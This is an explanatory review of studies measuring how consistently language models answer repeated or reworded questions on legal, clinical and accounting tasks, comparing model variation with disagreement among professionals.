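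Several differences could explain the conflict. The models were older, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, and ran at default settings, which make token choice partly random. The researchers acknowledge that providers may also have updated some of the models during the month.

The intraclass correlation, which Alsagheer and colleagues partly relied on, is also easy to misread. It compares the differences between questions with the differences between runs. For example, a model might always answer 95 of 100 questions correctly and get the other five right half the time. Its answers would hardly vary, yet the intraclass correlation of its right-or-wrong scores would be only about 0.49 out of 1, because its accuracy differs so little between questions. An accurate and fairly steady model can therefore have a low value, so a low value does not show that a model lacks genuine legal reasoning,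 although Alsagheer and colleagues suggest it does.

A stable overall accuracy score can make a model look more repeatable than it is. *LAMUS* (2026) used a small model, Llama 3 8B, to classify legal arguments in US court decisions, and ran it ten times with different seeds. Accuracy stayed between 73.7% and 75.6%. The paper describes this as high reproducibility, which is true of the overall score, but individual classifications may have changed a good deal between runs, with gains and losses cancelling out.

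### Newer models and commercial products

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more recent models and reported what happened to each answer. They gave the models a contract and a statement about it, for example that the recipient may copy confidential information, and asked whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. The contracts came from a public collection with existing answers.

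In the part of the study closest to a pure repetition test, the researchers sent four systems the same request twelve times for each of 30 statements. Three were general language models, and the fourth, Jev, has a built-in interface for choosing among fixed answers. The researchers mixed the identical requests with another twelve per statement that varied in layout, showing the statement alone or with 16 others and asking for one answer or all 17.

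| System | Same answer in all 12 identical requests | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Same answer when the layout varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 5 | 23 of 30 |
| Jev | 29 of 30 | 5 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 2 | 22 of 30 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed its answer to an identical request, and it was wrong every time on five of the 30 statements, so repeating a question would have exposed none of its errors. Terra changed its answer on six of the statements. Taking the majority answer from three identical requests hardly helped any of the systems, with changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 0.40 percentage points to a gain of 0.41.

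Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed on one statement when the layout stayed the same and on seven when it varied. A lawyer who pasted the same contract into a longer checklist could get a different answer, even though repeating the identical prompt would almost never produce one.

In an earlier round, Zhang and colleagues tested ten systems on 30 statements, with three requests in each of four layouts. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer every time on 28 statements, but six of those answers were wrong, the most of any system. Sonnet 5 was consistent on 25 statements, and only one of those answers was wrong.

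These results are much steadier than those on complex analysis in the 12,000-run study, but the newer models may be only part of the reason, because choosing one of three labels for a statement is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to writing a legal memo. No published test appears to repeat Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, or similarly open ones, with 2026 models.

There also appears to be no published repeated-run test of a commercial legal research product. The National Law Review article asserts that such products inherit the inconsistency of the models they are built on. This is plausible, but the study tested only the underlying models. A product's database search could make its answers more consistent if it always returned the same cases, or less consistent if its results varied between runs.

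Researchers have tested these products for other faults. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025) evaluated tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for hallucination, the production of false or invented material. In 2024, the law professor Lee Peoples compared Lexis+ AI with four general AI systems on seven legal exercises, scoring the quality of their analysis. According to Niedringhaus's review in Jotwell, Peoples also wrote that people who repeat identical prompts "will never receive the same responses". That may often be true of the wording of long answers, but Gemini's 30 unchanged answers show that conclusions can stay the same.

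### Rewording the question instead of repeating it

Much of the legal debate about unreliable models concerns "ordinary meaning", or how an ordinary speaker of English would understand the words of a contract or statute. In a 2024 case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that this use of models faces a "reliability gap", because the method must be consistent and reproducible enough to trust. A model could fail that requirement by answering differently when a judge repeats or rephrases a question.

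The largest controlled test in this debate measured only the effect of rewording questions. In *Prompting from the bench*, a fuller version of the work summarised in *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 imagined insurance disputes. They worded each question in nine ways. One version asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the options to "no or yes", and a third asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was covered.

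The model gave the same judgment across all nine versions in only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Random choice of tokens cannot explain the variation, because the researchers read the probabilities of the first token directly instead of having the software pick one.

Some of the nine versions were worded less naturally than others, and anyone might stumble when asked whether they disagree that John is not covered. But even after the researchers removed the four versions that most often produced an answer that differed from the rest, the answers to the remaining five matched in only 33% of cases. GPT-4 was more consistent than most models, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes. Most of the others were smaller models with little or no training beyond the basic stages, and a law firm would be unlikely to use them today.

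Three of the models gave the same answer for all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. They could have scored as perfectly consistent on a repeated-run test, even though their answers evidently did not depend on the facts.

Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party could reword a question until a model gave a favourable answer. If the model's answers also vary between runs, the party could instead resend the same question until it got an answer it liked.

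Carissa Chen's *The Ordinary Reader Test for Large Language Models*, described in a Harvard Law School report on a panel discussion, is harder to classify. Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, using more than 800,000 queries. That averages more than 500 queries per question for each model, which is ample for measuring run-to-run variation.

The findings in the report concern changes other than run-to-run variation. Answers to a question such as whether a tomato is a vegetable could differ after a few months, when the provider might have changed the model. They could also shift when Chen added an irrelevant sentence, such as "Red is the best color in the world", or when someone altered the training data. These findings are good reasons for a judge to be careful, but they do not measure how often the same question, sent twice in one afternoon, would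 get two different answers.

### Whether hard cases are the least stable

Closely balanced cases should, in theory, be less stable. Suppose a model is about to name the winning party. If it gives one side a probability of 95% and the other 5%, two runs at a temperature of 1 will agree about 90% of the time. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, they will agree only about half the time. At temperature zero, the small rounding differences described earlier can change the answer only when two tokens are nearly tied, and a balanced case has more points where that can happen. A near-tie can also come before the conclusion, for example over whether a restriction is "necessary", and the rest of the analysis will probably follow from whichever token is chosen there.

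This would matter particularly to litigators. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a game-theory model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which only the most evenly balanced cases go to trial. If that is roughly right, litigators will often ask about the kind of case where chance has the most influence.

The data do not clearly show that the balance of the legal arguments caused most of the instability. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard cases, so they had no easy ones for comparison. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 11.5 expected by chance. If the balance of the arguments were the main cause, the same questions should have been unstable for every model. The correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's stability explained at most about 3% of the variation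 in another's.

The balance of the arguments may still matter more than those correlations suggest, because the effect of difficulty is harder to detect when all the cases are hard. The summaries may also have been less balanced than the cases. The three models agreed with one another in 70% to 79% of comparisons, much more often than with the courts, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that condensing a case may have tilted it towards one side. The other studies found the expected pattern, with steady answers on multiple-choice questions and unsteady ones on complex analysis, but those tasks also differ in length, number of parts and how many answers are acceptable. A cleaner test would give the same models settled and disputed questions in the same format.

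Lawyers can also disagree on a question that a model answers the same way every time. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers. Where the grading rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split two to one, but 22 of the 26 models gave grades in or near the majority's range. This shows that models can agree where ambiguous rules divide experts, though the agreement is between different models rather than between runs of the same model.

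*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* gives a starker example, drawn from 158,388 pieces of advice by five AI systems. The question, a classic dispute in contract theory, was whether to break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A lawyer who repeatedly asked GPT-5 that question would not learn that another leading model would almost always advise the opposite.

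## Repeated-run tests on clinical cases, and the comparison with human variation

Clinical tests gave similar results to the legal ones. Recent models usually repeat an answer when they choose from a short list of options, and vary more when they have to name a dose, write advice or place an order. Doctors and nurses vary too, and in studies that compared doctors with models, the doctors' answers were more spread out. But those studies measured how much doctors differ from one another, whereas run-to-run variation is more like one doctor giving two different answers to the same question.

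### Early tests of diagnosis and triage

Heston and Lewis, who found that ChatGPT changed its scoring weights for chest-pain patients from session to session, also gave it a harder task. It had to name the most likely diagnosis for simulated patients, given 44 facts about each, such as age, smoking and whether the pain got worse with a deep breath, but no test results. The researchers then sorted the diagnoses into five categories: heart and circulation, lungs, digestive system, muscles and bones, and unknown.

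At least three of the five sessions agreed on the category for 56% of the patients, at least four agreed for 22%, and all five agreed for only 5%. If the sessions had picked among five categories at random, three or more would have agreed 29% of the time, so ChatGPT did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. ChatGPT also tended to choose the first test to fit its diagnosis. A patient diagnosed with heart disease in one session and acid reflux in another might have had a heart tracing first in one and an endoscopy, a camera passed into the stomach, in the other.

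In each session ChatGPT processed the whole file of patients at once, apparently with a single set of rules. The study therefore compares five sets of rules, not thousands of separate judgements, and another five sessions might have agreed noticeably more or less. (The paper also reports that ChatGPT differed 48% of the time from HEART, a second chest-pain score, but that figure, like the 45% for TIMI, does not compare sessions.)

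*Toward Clinical Generative AI* describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT triaged 61 written emergency cases, rating how urgently each patient needed care on a five-level Canadian scale. The researchers wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each one 30 times on every case, collecting 10,980 answers. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 21% of the variation in the answers, while changing the prompt accounted for 4%. ChatGPT chose the correct level 47.5% of the time.

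Those percentages come from a method that engineers use to check measuring instruments. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, a similar test on simulated disaster victims, defines both as shares of the total variation. The total includes real differences between patients, so the 21% does not mean that ChatGPT changed its answer for 21% of them. The percentages do show that repeating a prompt changed the answers more than switching to another one. But the contract and insurance tests suggested that wording matters more than repetition. The difference may be due to the older model, or to the triage prompts, which all asked for the same thing in similar ways.

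An early exam test showed that a model's total score can stay steady while many of its answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took a 335-question exam five times and scored between 60% and 62% each time, but it kept the same answer on only 67% to 79% of the questions from one attempt to the next.

### Drug doses and prescriptions

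A doctor who looks up a dose in a hospital drug reference finds the same entry every time. For *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free AI systems for antibiotic doses between July and September 2025. Their three invented patients all had failing kidneys, and two were on a machine that filters the blood and also removes some of the drug, so the right dose was hard to work out. Each of the six investigators gave the same three cases to one system three times, using a new browser session each time.

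The researchers measured variation as the gap between the highest and lowest daily doses, expressed as a percentage of the lowest. Doses of 200 mg and 2,000 mg, for example, differ by 900%.

| System | Average variation in daily dose |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 50% |
| Claude | 108% |
| Copilot | 126% |
| Gemini | 248% |
| Perplexity | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 469% |

A 469% difference means that the highest dose is almost six times the lowest. Too little antibiotic can leave an infection untreated, and too much cefepime, one of the two drugs in the test, can harm the nervous system. ChatGPT acknowledged no uncertainty in any of the 18 answers that the researchers checked for it, so nothing in them would have alerted the user. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers and sometimes declined to give a dose.

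The averages are based on three cases per system, so one extreme answer could have moved them a lot. Newer models may do better. Experts accept a range of doses for patients like these, but Hambrick and colleagues, who include kidney specialists and pharmacologists, judged the largest gaps to be far beyond any clinically acceptable range.

In a later test, reported in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five models checked the same prescriptions for errors in two separate rounds. The two least consistent models, Doubao and Qwen, changed their answers most often on whether two drugs interact and whether a drug suits the diagnosis. They were steady on more mechanical errors, such as the wrong form of a drug or the wrong way of giving it. Pharmacy software has long checked for interactions using fixed lists, so users have good reason to expect the same answer twice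 on this task.

That study reports intraclass correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between the two rounds, which it rates as good to excellent. Intraclass correlations can overstate the consistency of a model whose scores are often close but not identical. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* had models grade written patient summaries five times, mostly on scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 2. Every model reached an intraclass correlation of at least 0.88. Fleiss' kappa, which counts only exact matches and corrects for chance, ranged from 0.32 to a perfect 1.00. Claude was fully stable, while the small model Mistral 7B had a high correlation but much weaker exact agreement.

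### Newer models on exam questions and patients' questions

Medical exam questions have produced some of the highest consistency figures, but the highest come from models that are not ordinary chatbots. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave 1,273 questions to 13 "decision models", which pick one of the options supplied and return a probability for each instead of writing text. Jev, from the contract test, is one of them. Over three runs, a model gave the same answer every time on 92.3% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers also tested ordinary language models, which were mostly more accurate, but ran each only once, so the figures do not show how consistent a chatbot would be.

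Four of the decision models never changed an answer. One of them, OpenAI's Luna Decisions, gave the same wrong answer three times to each of 137 questions.

Jev changed its answer on only 24 questions, but it returned the same four probabilities in all three runs on 45% of questions. Changes in the probabilities would matter to a hospital that accepted answers rated 0.90 or higher and sent the rest to a person. Freyer and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an answer that gets 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next. The answer is the same, but a person reviews it only in the first case. Jev's probabilities changed by about 0.015 on average, so the decision to send an answer for review would change only for answers close to the threshold.

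Ordinary language models also gave consistent answers when a question had one correct option. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling for thalassemia*, which tested models on an inherited blood disorder, the four models repeated their answers to single-choice questions 93% to 95% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, which presumably allowed several correct options, they did so 72% to 84% of the time. This fits the legal finding that answers become less consistent as they gain more parts.

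A model can answer an exam consistently overall but still vary on a question where a wrong answer is dangerous. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek took exams on reviving newborn babies three times, and agreement between runs was high (kappa of about 0.90 or higher throughout). But on a Chinese-language exam, ChatGPT was wrong in two of three runs on a question about how much fluid to give after a dose of epinephrine, a drug that stimulates the heart.

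Patients usually ask open questions and get several paragraphs back. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, each question twice. Respiratory physicians assessed the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The two answers were clinically consistent on 94.0% of the questions for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. On the remaining nine, 16 and 23 questions, respectively, a patient's advice would have depended on which answer they got.

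The researchers collected the two answers about ten days apart through public chat pages, so an unannounced update could have caused some of the changes. Consistent advice was also not always safe. ChatGPT's first answer was unacceptable on 18 questions, but only nine of its answer pairs were inconsistent, so at least nine of the unacceptable answers were followed by a second answer that was clinically consistent with the first.

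*Large language models for late-life depression* found somewhat lower consistency with the same kind of test. It compared 30 pairs of answers from each of three chatbots and judged 27 pairs consistent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini and 22 for Doubao. In two of Doubao's pairs the answers contradicted each other, and in four they differed substantially on how urgently the person should seek care. With only 30 pairs, ChatGPT's true consistency rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%.

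### Choices between two defensible treatments

Some clinical decisions have no agreed right answer, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or let them go home. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 such cases. An AI system drafted them, and two physicians had to approve each one. Every case offers two recommendations that a reasonable doctor might make, and either one sacrifices something, such as the patient's freedom or safety.

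The researchers put each case to 12 models ten times at a temperature of 1, and to 25 US-based physicians once. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, where *p* is the share of answers that favour the first recommendation:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47, seven to three gives 0.88, and an even split gives the maximum of 1.

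Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases (a median entropy of zero). GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and three others did so on at least three quarters. These results are much steadier than those of the older systems in the blood-thinner test, where four out of six gave different answers between runs on a similar choice, although that test used only one case.

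Recommendations still varied on some cases despite the median of zero. A typical model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the cases. On the rest, about nine of the 50, it gave the less common recommendation at least twice. As in the appeals test, the runs may also have missed some answers that a model gives only occasionally.

### When the answer is an order

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a patient's record and then ordering a blood test. Tests of such agents usually run each task once and report whether the agent passed. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and compared the orders the agents placed.

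The study used 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, all of types that can involve an order or a new entry in the record. Some tasks always require one, such as recording a blood pressure, while others require one only under certain conditions, such as ordering magnesium if the patient's last level was recent and low. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, performed every task at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs.

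In the table, "order" means any entry that the agent tried to make. The researchers counted two orders as different if they went to different addresses in the record system or if anything in them differed. They left out tasks on which a model placed no orders in any of its five runs, since there was nothing to compare.

| Number of tasks on which | Qwen at 0.05 | Qwen at 0.7 | Llama at 0.05 | Llama at 0.7 |
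|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| the orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| some runs placed an order and others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| the clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| the pass-or-fail result changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

At the higher temperature of 0.7, Llama never placed the same orders in all five runs of any task that involved an order. The number of tasks with differing orders can rise but not fall as runs are added, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared the runs in pairs. Two runs of the same task produced different orders 78% of the time for Llama at 0.7 and 8% of the time for Qwen at 0.05.

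Some of the differences would matter to a patient. In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for the upper reading, another entered 118 under the code for the lower reading, and a third entered 77 under the code for the lower reading. In a task about magnesium, one run ordered a gram of magnesium, while another only added an observation to the record. In the 28 tasks where clinical content differed between runs, the runs most often differed in the code for a test or procedure (23 tasks) or a recorded value (18). The medication changed in five tasks and the dose in three.

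The missing orders would be harder to notice, because an order that an agent never placed leaves no sign in the record. Across the 26 tasks on which it was inconsistent, Llama left out the order in 72 runs and declared the task finished in 61 of them. Not all of these omissions were mistakes, because in the conditional tasks the run that placed an order may have been the wrong one.

To test whether an order's address mattered, the researchers sent an identical request to two addresses that the agents had used. The record system created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench does not pass orders on to the record system and returns a success message for any readable order, so an agent that used the wrong address had no chance to correct the mistake.

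On 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders changed while the pass-or-fail result stayed the same. Across both models and temperatures, this happened in 38 cases, and in 36 of them the agent failed all five times. In the other two it passed every time, and the orders differed only in the label beside an identical procedure code, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral". So the test shows that weak agents fail in different ways, but no agent that passed a task every time changed what it actually ordered.

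Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers had compressed them to run on a single consumer graphics card. They passed only 18% to 31% of their runs. Hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company might use models of this size, so the results have some practical relevance, but the pass rates are weak evidence about larger models. Compression alone does not explain the variation, because when the researchers reran Qwen at 0.7 with less compression, its orders still varied on all ten tasks where they had varied before. The cause was now more often a missing order than one sent to the wrong address. Many of the errors came from agents writing the technical requests by hand, which a newer version of MedAgentBench no longer requires.

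The same study independently supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation of variation at temperature zero. When the researchers sent one request at a time, each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting produced identical text in all 20 runs. Four of the 12 produced more than one text when other requests arrived at the same moment. In the one example the paper describes, the wording changed but the recommended action did not.

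A larger model also changed its answers while its overall score held steady. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSeekAgent*, had GPT-5.6 Sol search real hospital records and predict outcomes such as the patient's next diagnoses or medications. Over five runs of 1,800 questions, its score stayed between 59.3% and 59.6%, but it gave the same set of answers in all five runs on only 70.8% of the questions. Agreement was probably lower on the questions that asked for lists of diagnoses or drugs, since 720 of the 1,800 needed only a yes or no.

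When the model received selected parts of the record instead of having to search, the share of unchanged answers rose only to 74.9%. Searching seems to add a little variation, but most of the variation occurs even when the evidence is the same. On a second set of questions, which included chest X-rays, only 29.7% of the agent's answers were identical in all five runs, although some of the differences were only in wording. Wu and colleagues tested predictions rather than orders, so their results don't show how often a leading model would treat the same patient differently.

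### How much professionals vary

Some may object that it is unfair to expect perfect repeatability from a model, because professionals are inconsistent too. In Howlett and Atkinson's *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage Process* (2012), for example, a trained nurse used charts to re-triage every emergency department patient from two separate months. Triage was inconsistent for 14% of the 2,838 patients in one month and 16% of the 3,091 in the other. The nurse used the same Canadian scale as the ChatGPT experiment, but the results are not comparable, because these figures are shares of patients and ChatGPT's 21% is a share of variation. Some of the disagreement between nurses may also reflect different information, since the original nurse had seen the patient and the reviewing nurse had only the chart.

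The most direct comparison between physicians and models concerns preventive care. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, started from a 2017 survey of 137 primary-care physicians. The survey described two patients with several health risks. Physicians rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to discuss each of 12 or 13 services, such as cancer screening or help with quitting smoking. They rated the services once for a 40-minute visit and once for a short visit with five minutes for prevention. The researchers gave the same survey to seven models, asking each to answer as 137 invented physicians whose ages, experience and type of practice matched the original group.

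The table shows the typical standard deviation of the ratings for a service, a measure of how far the 137 answers spread around their average.

| | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, long visit | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| First patient, short visit | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Second patient, long visit | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Second patient, short visit | 1.33 | 0.53 |

The physicians' ratings were about twice as spread out as the models', or more. Avnat and colleagues call this a difference in consistency, but repeated-run tests measure consistency across identical requests, and here each request to a model described a different physician. Identical requests would probably have produced even less variation, since differences between the descriptions could not have affected the models' ratings.

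A bigger problem with the physicians' figures is that each physician completed the survey only once. Suppose one doctor always rates diet advice 5 and another always rates it 2. Their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, although neither doctor ever changes her mind. A survey completed once cannot distinguish disagreement between doctors from one doctor's inconsistency over time. The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' test also saw each case only once. Their median entropy of 0.855 corresponds to 18 of the 25 choosing one recommendation and seven the other. Two physicians picked at random from that group would disagree 42% of the time, but each might give the same answer every time they saw the case.

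The closest human equivalent of a repeated run would be to give one doctor the same case twice, with enough time in between for her to forget her first answer. None of these studies did that, so while they show that a group of doctors varies more than one recent model does, they cannot show whether an individual doctor is less consistent than the model.

The same gap exists in other professions. In the appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, one judge in three dissented, and the three Thai bar examiners split two to one where the grading rules were open to interpretation. People who label financial text for researchers also sometimes disagree. These disagreements between people do not show how often a judge, an examiner or an accountant would decide the same case differently on another day.

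### Whether human variation excuses model variation

How much human inconsistency matters as a comparison depends partly on what the model replaces. Risk scores and drug references do not vary, so any variation in a model that replaces them is a step backwards. When the model gives an opinion that a colleague would otherwise give, human disagreement is a fairer standard, and a recent model choosing between two treatments may well meet it.

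But when a model gives the same answer every time, its users can miss the fact that doctors disagree. If 18 of 25 physicians would recommend one treatment and seven the other, patients who each see a different doctor will receive both recommendations, in roughly those proportions. Patients who all consult that model will receive only one, even if they ask ten times. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single widely used model could in this way spread its priorities to many patients. They found that most models' priorities fell within the range of the physicians', but that the models differed considerably from one another. A hospital that chooses one model therefore also chooses how to weigh, say, a patient's wishes against their safety, perhaps without realising it.

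In the preventive-care study, for example, physicians were divided over some lifestyle services, such as advice on diet and exercise during short visits, and 38% said they would probably or definitely raise the subject. Only 8.8% of the physicians invented by the models said the same. The models' answers varied less partly because they rarely included a view that more than a third of real doctors held, and the lifestyle advice they neglected is among the more effective kinds of prevention. However, several models chose services that would add more years of life per service than the physicians' choices would.

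Another reply to the objection is that people can learn to anticipate human differences. Colleagues may know that one consultant admits almost everyone with chest pain while another sends many patients home, and they can allow for it or ask the other consultant for a second opinion. When a model changes its answer between identical runs, nothing about the patient or the person asking explains the change. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested whether clinicians predict one another's decisions well. Doctors may also be inconsistent in ways nobody can foresee.

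Chandak and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a model varied on a case and how much the physicians disagreed about it. The average correlation was −0.005, and the highest for any model was 0.29. A strong relationship would have let clinicians use their experience of which cases are hard to judge when to ask a model again. This was a weak test, however, because the models varied so little. The preventive-care study did find one pattern that doctors and models shared, which was that their ratings were more spread out for the short visits, when there was time for only a few of the services.

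## Repeated-run tests on accounting and finance tasks

Language models usually give the same answer when they sort financial sentences into two or three categories. Their answers vary more when they forecast an amount or carry out several steps of research. Even when a model reaches the same conclusion twice, it may have used different evidence each time. This matters in auditing because other people check how the audit team reached its conclusion.

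### Why auditors need to repeat work

The people who check an audit often took no part in it. A second partner may review the file before the firm signs its opinion, and an inspector may open it a year or more later. US rules on audit documentation therefore require the file to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded.

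A team can meet that requirement with a model whose answers vary, as long as it saves the model's answer and the evidence behind it. Checking the work by redoing it is harder. If an inspector has the firm's model reread 200 leases and it classifies 12 of them differently, the inspector is in the same position as the partner with two opposite memos, because the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

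Banks may face a stricter standard. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) write in *LLM Output Drift* that financial institutions must be able to reproduce AI-driven decisions for their regulators months or years later.

### Fifty runs of common research tasks

*Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) is the largest of these tests, with more than 3.4 million outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. It covers five kinds of task that accounting and finance researchers often give to models: classification, sentiment analysis, summarising, answering questions and forecasting. Wang and Wang set the temperature to zero and ran each task 50 times over 50 days, so unannounced model updates may have caused some of the variation.

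The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, the only model that did every task.

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sentence in an annual report is about the future | Same label in all 50 runs | 96.2% of sentences |
| Place a sentence from a Federal Reserve statement on a five-step scale, from favouring low interest rates to favouring high ones | Same label in all 50 runs | 55.7% of sentences |
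| Label financial text as positive, negative or neutral | Agreement between two runs | Over 97.5% |
| Summarise management's discussion in an annual report | Average difference in length between two runs | About 8.5% |
| Answer an analyst's question as a company executive | Average difference in length between two runs | 8.2% |
| Forecast a company's earnings | Average difference in amount between two runs | 6.2% |

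The 55.7% is a strict measure, like the one in the appeals test, because a model that gave its usual label 99% of the time would still give a different one at least once in 50 runs on about 40% of sentences. Corrected for chance, agreement on the Federal Reserve task was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.86. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on this task, at 0.91.

Newer models' forecasts varied less between runs. Two GPT-3.5 Turbo forecasts for the same company differed by 9.9% on average, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. Each of the three models almost always repeated its prediction of whether earnings would rise or fall.

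The summaries show how a high consistency score can mislead. Wang and Wang used software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Summaries of the same document scored 0.98 on average. But a separate model gave two summaries of the same annual-report discussion the same tone label only 84% of the time. An investor could be more optimistic after reading one summary than after reading the other.

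Wang and Wang also compared the models with experts who had labelled the tone of more than 4,000 sentences from financial news. GPT-4o-mini's runs agreed more than the experts did on 52.5% of the sentences and less on 4.8%, with ties on the rest. Even on sentences where the experts had disagreed, the models' runs agreed about 97% to 98% of the time. As with the physicians, though, this compares different people with repeated runs of one model.

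### Combining several runs

Combining the results of a few runs made them steadier. Wang and Wang tested this on the Federal Reserve sentences that had received different labels in different runs. A single GPT-4o-mini run gave a sentence's most common label about 82% of the time, and a vote among three to five runs raised this to about 91%. Averaging five runs cut the typical difference in summary length from 8.5% to 3%.

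Majority voting across runs did not always improve accuracy. On news sentences where runs had disagreed, it raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score from 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.29 to below 0.23. Voting makes a model's most frequent answer even more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model misclassifies a sentence in 70% of runs, a vote among five runs will misclassify it about 84% of the time.

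### Whether smaller models are more repeatable

Khatchadourian and Franco compared five models of different sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The models answered questions about banks' annual filings, wrote database queries and summarised information for clients. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how often the outputs were identical at temperature zero.

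| Model | Where it ran | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Researchers' own machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3, 8 billion | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM's cloud | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

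Khatchadourian and Franco advise banks to use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. They call the larger models' inconsistency "an emergent property of model architecture".

This advice rests on small samples. A score of 12.5% means two runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. Even the perfect scores have an interval of 81% to 100%. These intervals account for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of models, and GPT-OSS was the only model of its size. The scores also require outputs to match exactly, so two database queries that returned the same total would count as different if one had an extra space. GPT-OSS's conclusions may therefore have varied much less often than the 12.5% score suggests.

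The difference between local and cloud hosting cannot alone explain the gap, because Granite was perfectly consistent on the same IBM service as GPT-OSS. But the two models may have run on different hardware or software, or shared it with different numbers of customers, and the test did not separate these differences from model size.

Other experiments kept the model the same and changed only how the server ran it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports sending 70 prompts, five times each, to a 31-billion-parameter model, with eight senders working at once. When the server added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 350 outputs matched those from earlier one-at-a-time requests. Without that fixed order, the wording varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. The same kind of fix made a larger model repeatable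 in a test by Thinking Machines Lab, which got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters.

Small models are not always repeatable either. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gave distinct outputs in about 9% of runs at temperature zero. On the questions about filings, the original paper reports 100% repeatability for the small models, but IBM's *Research Papers*, a web page about the project, reports 93.75%, or 15 runs out of 16.

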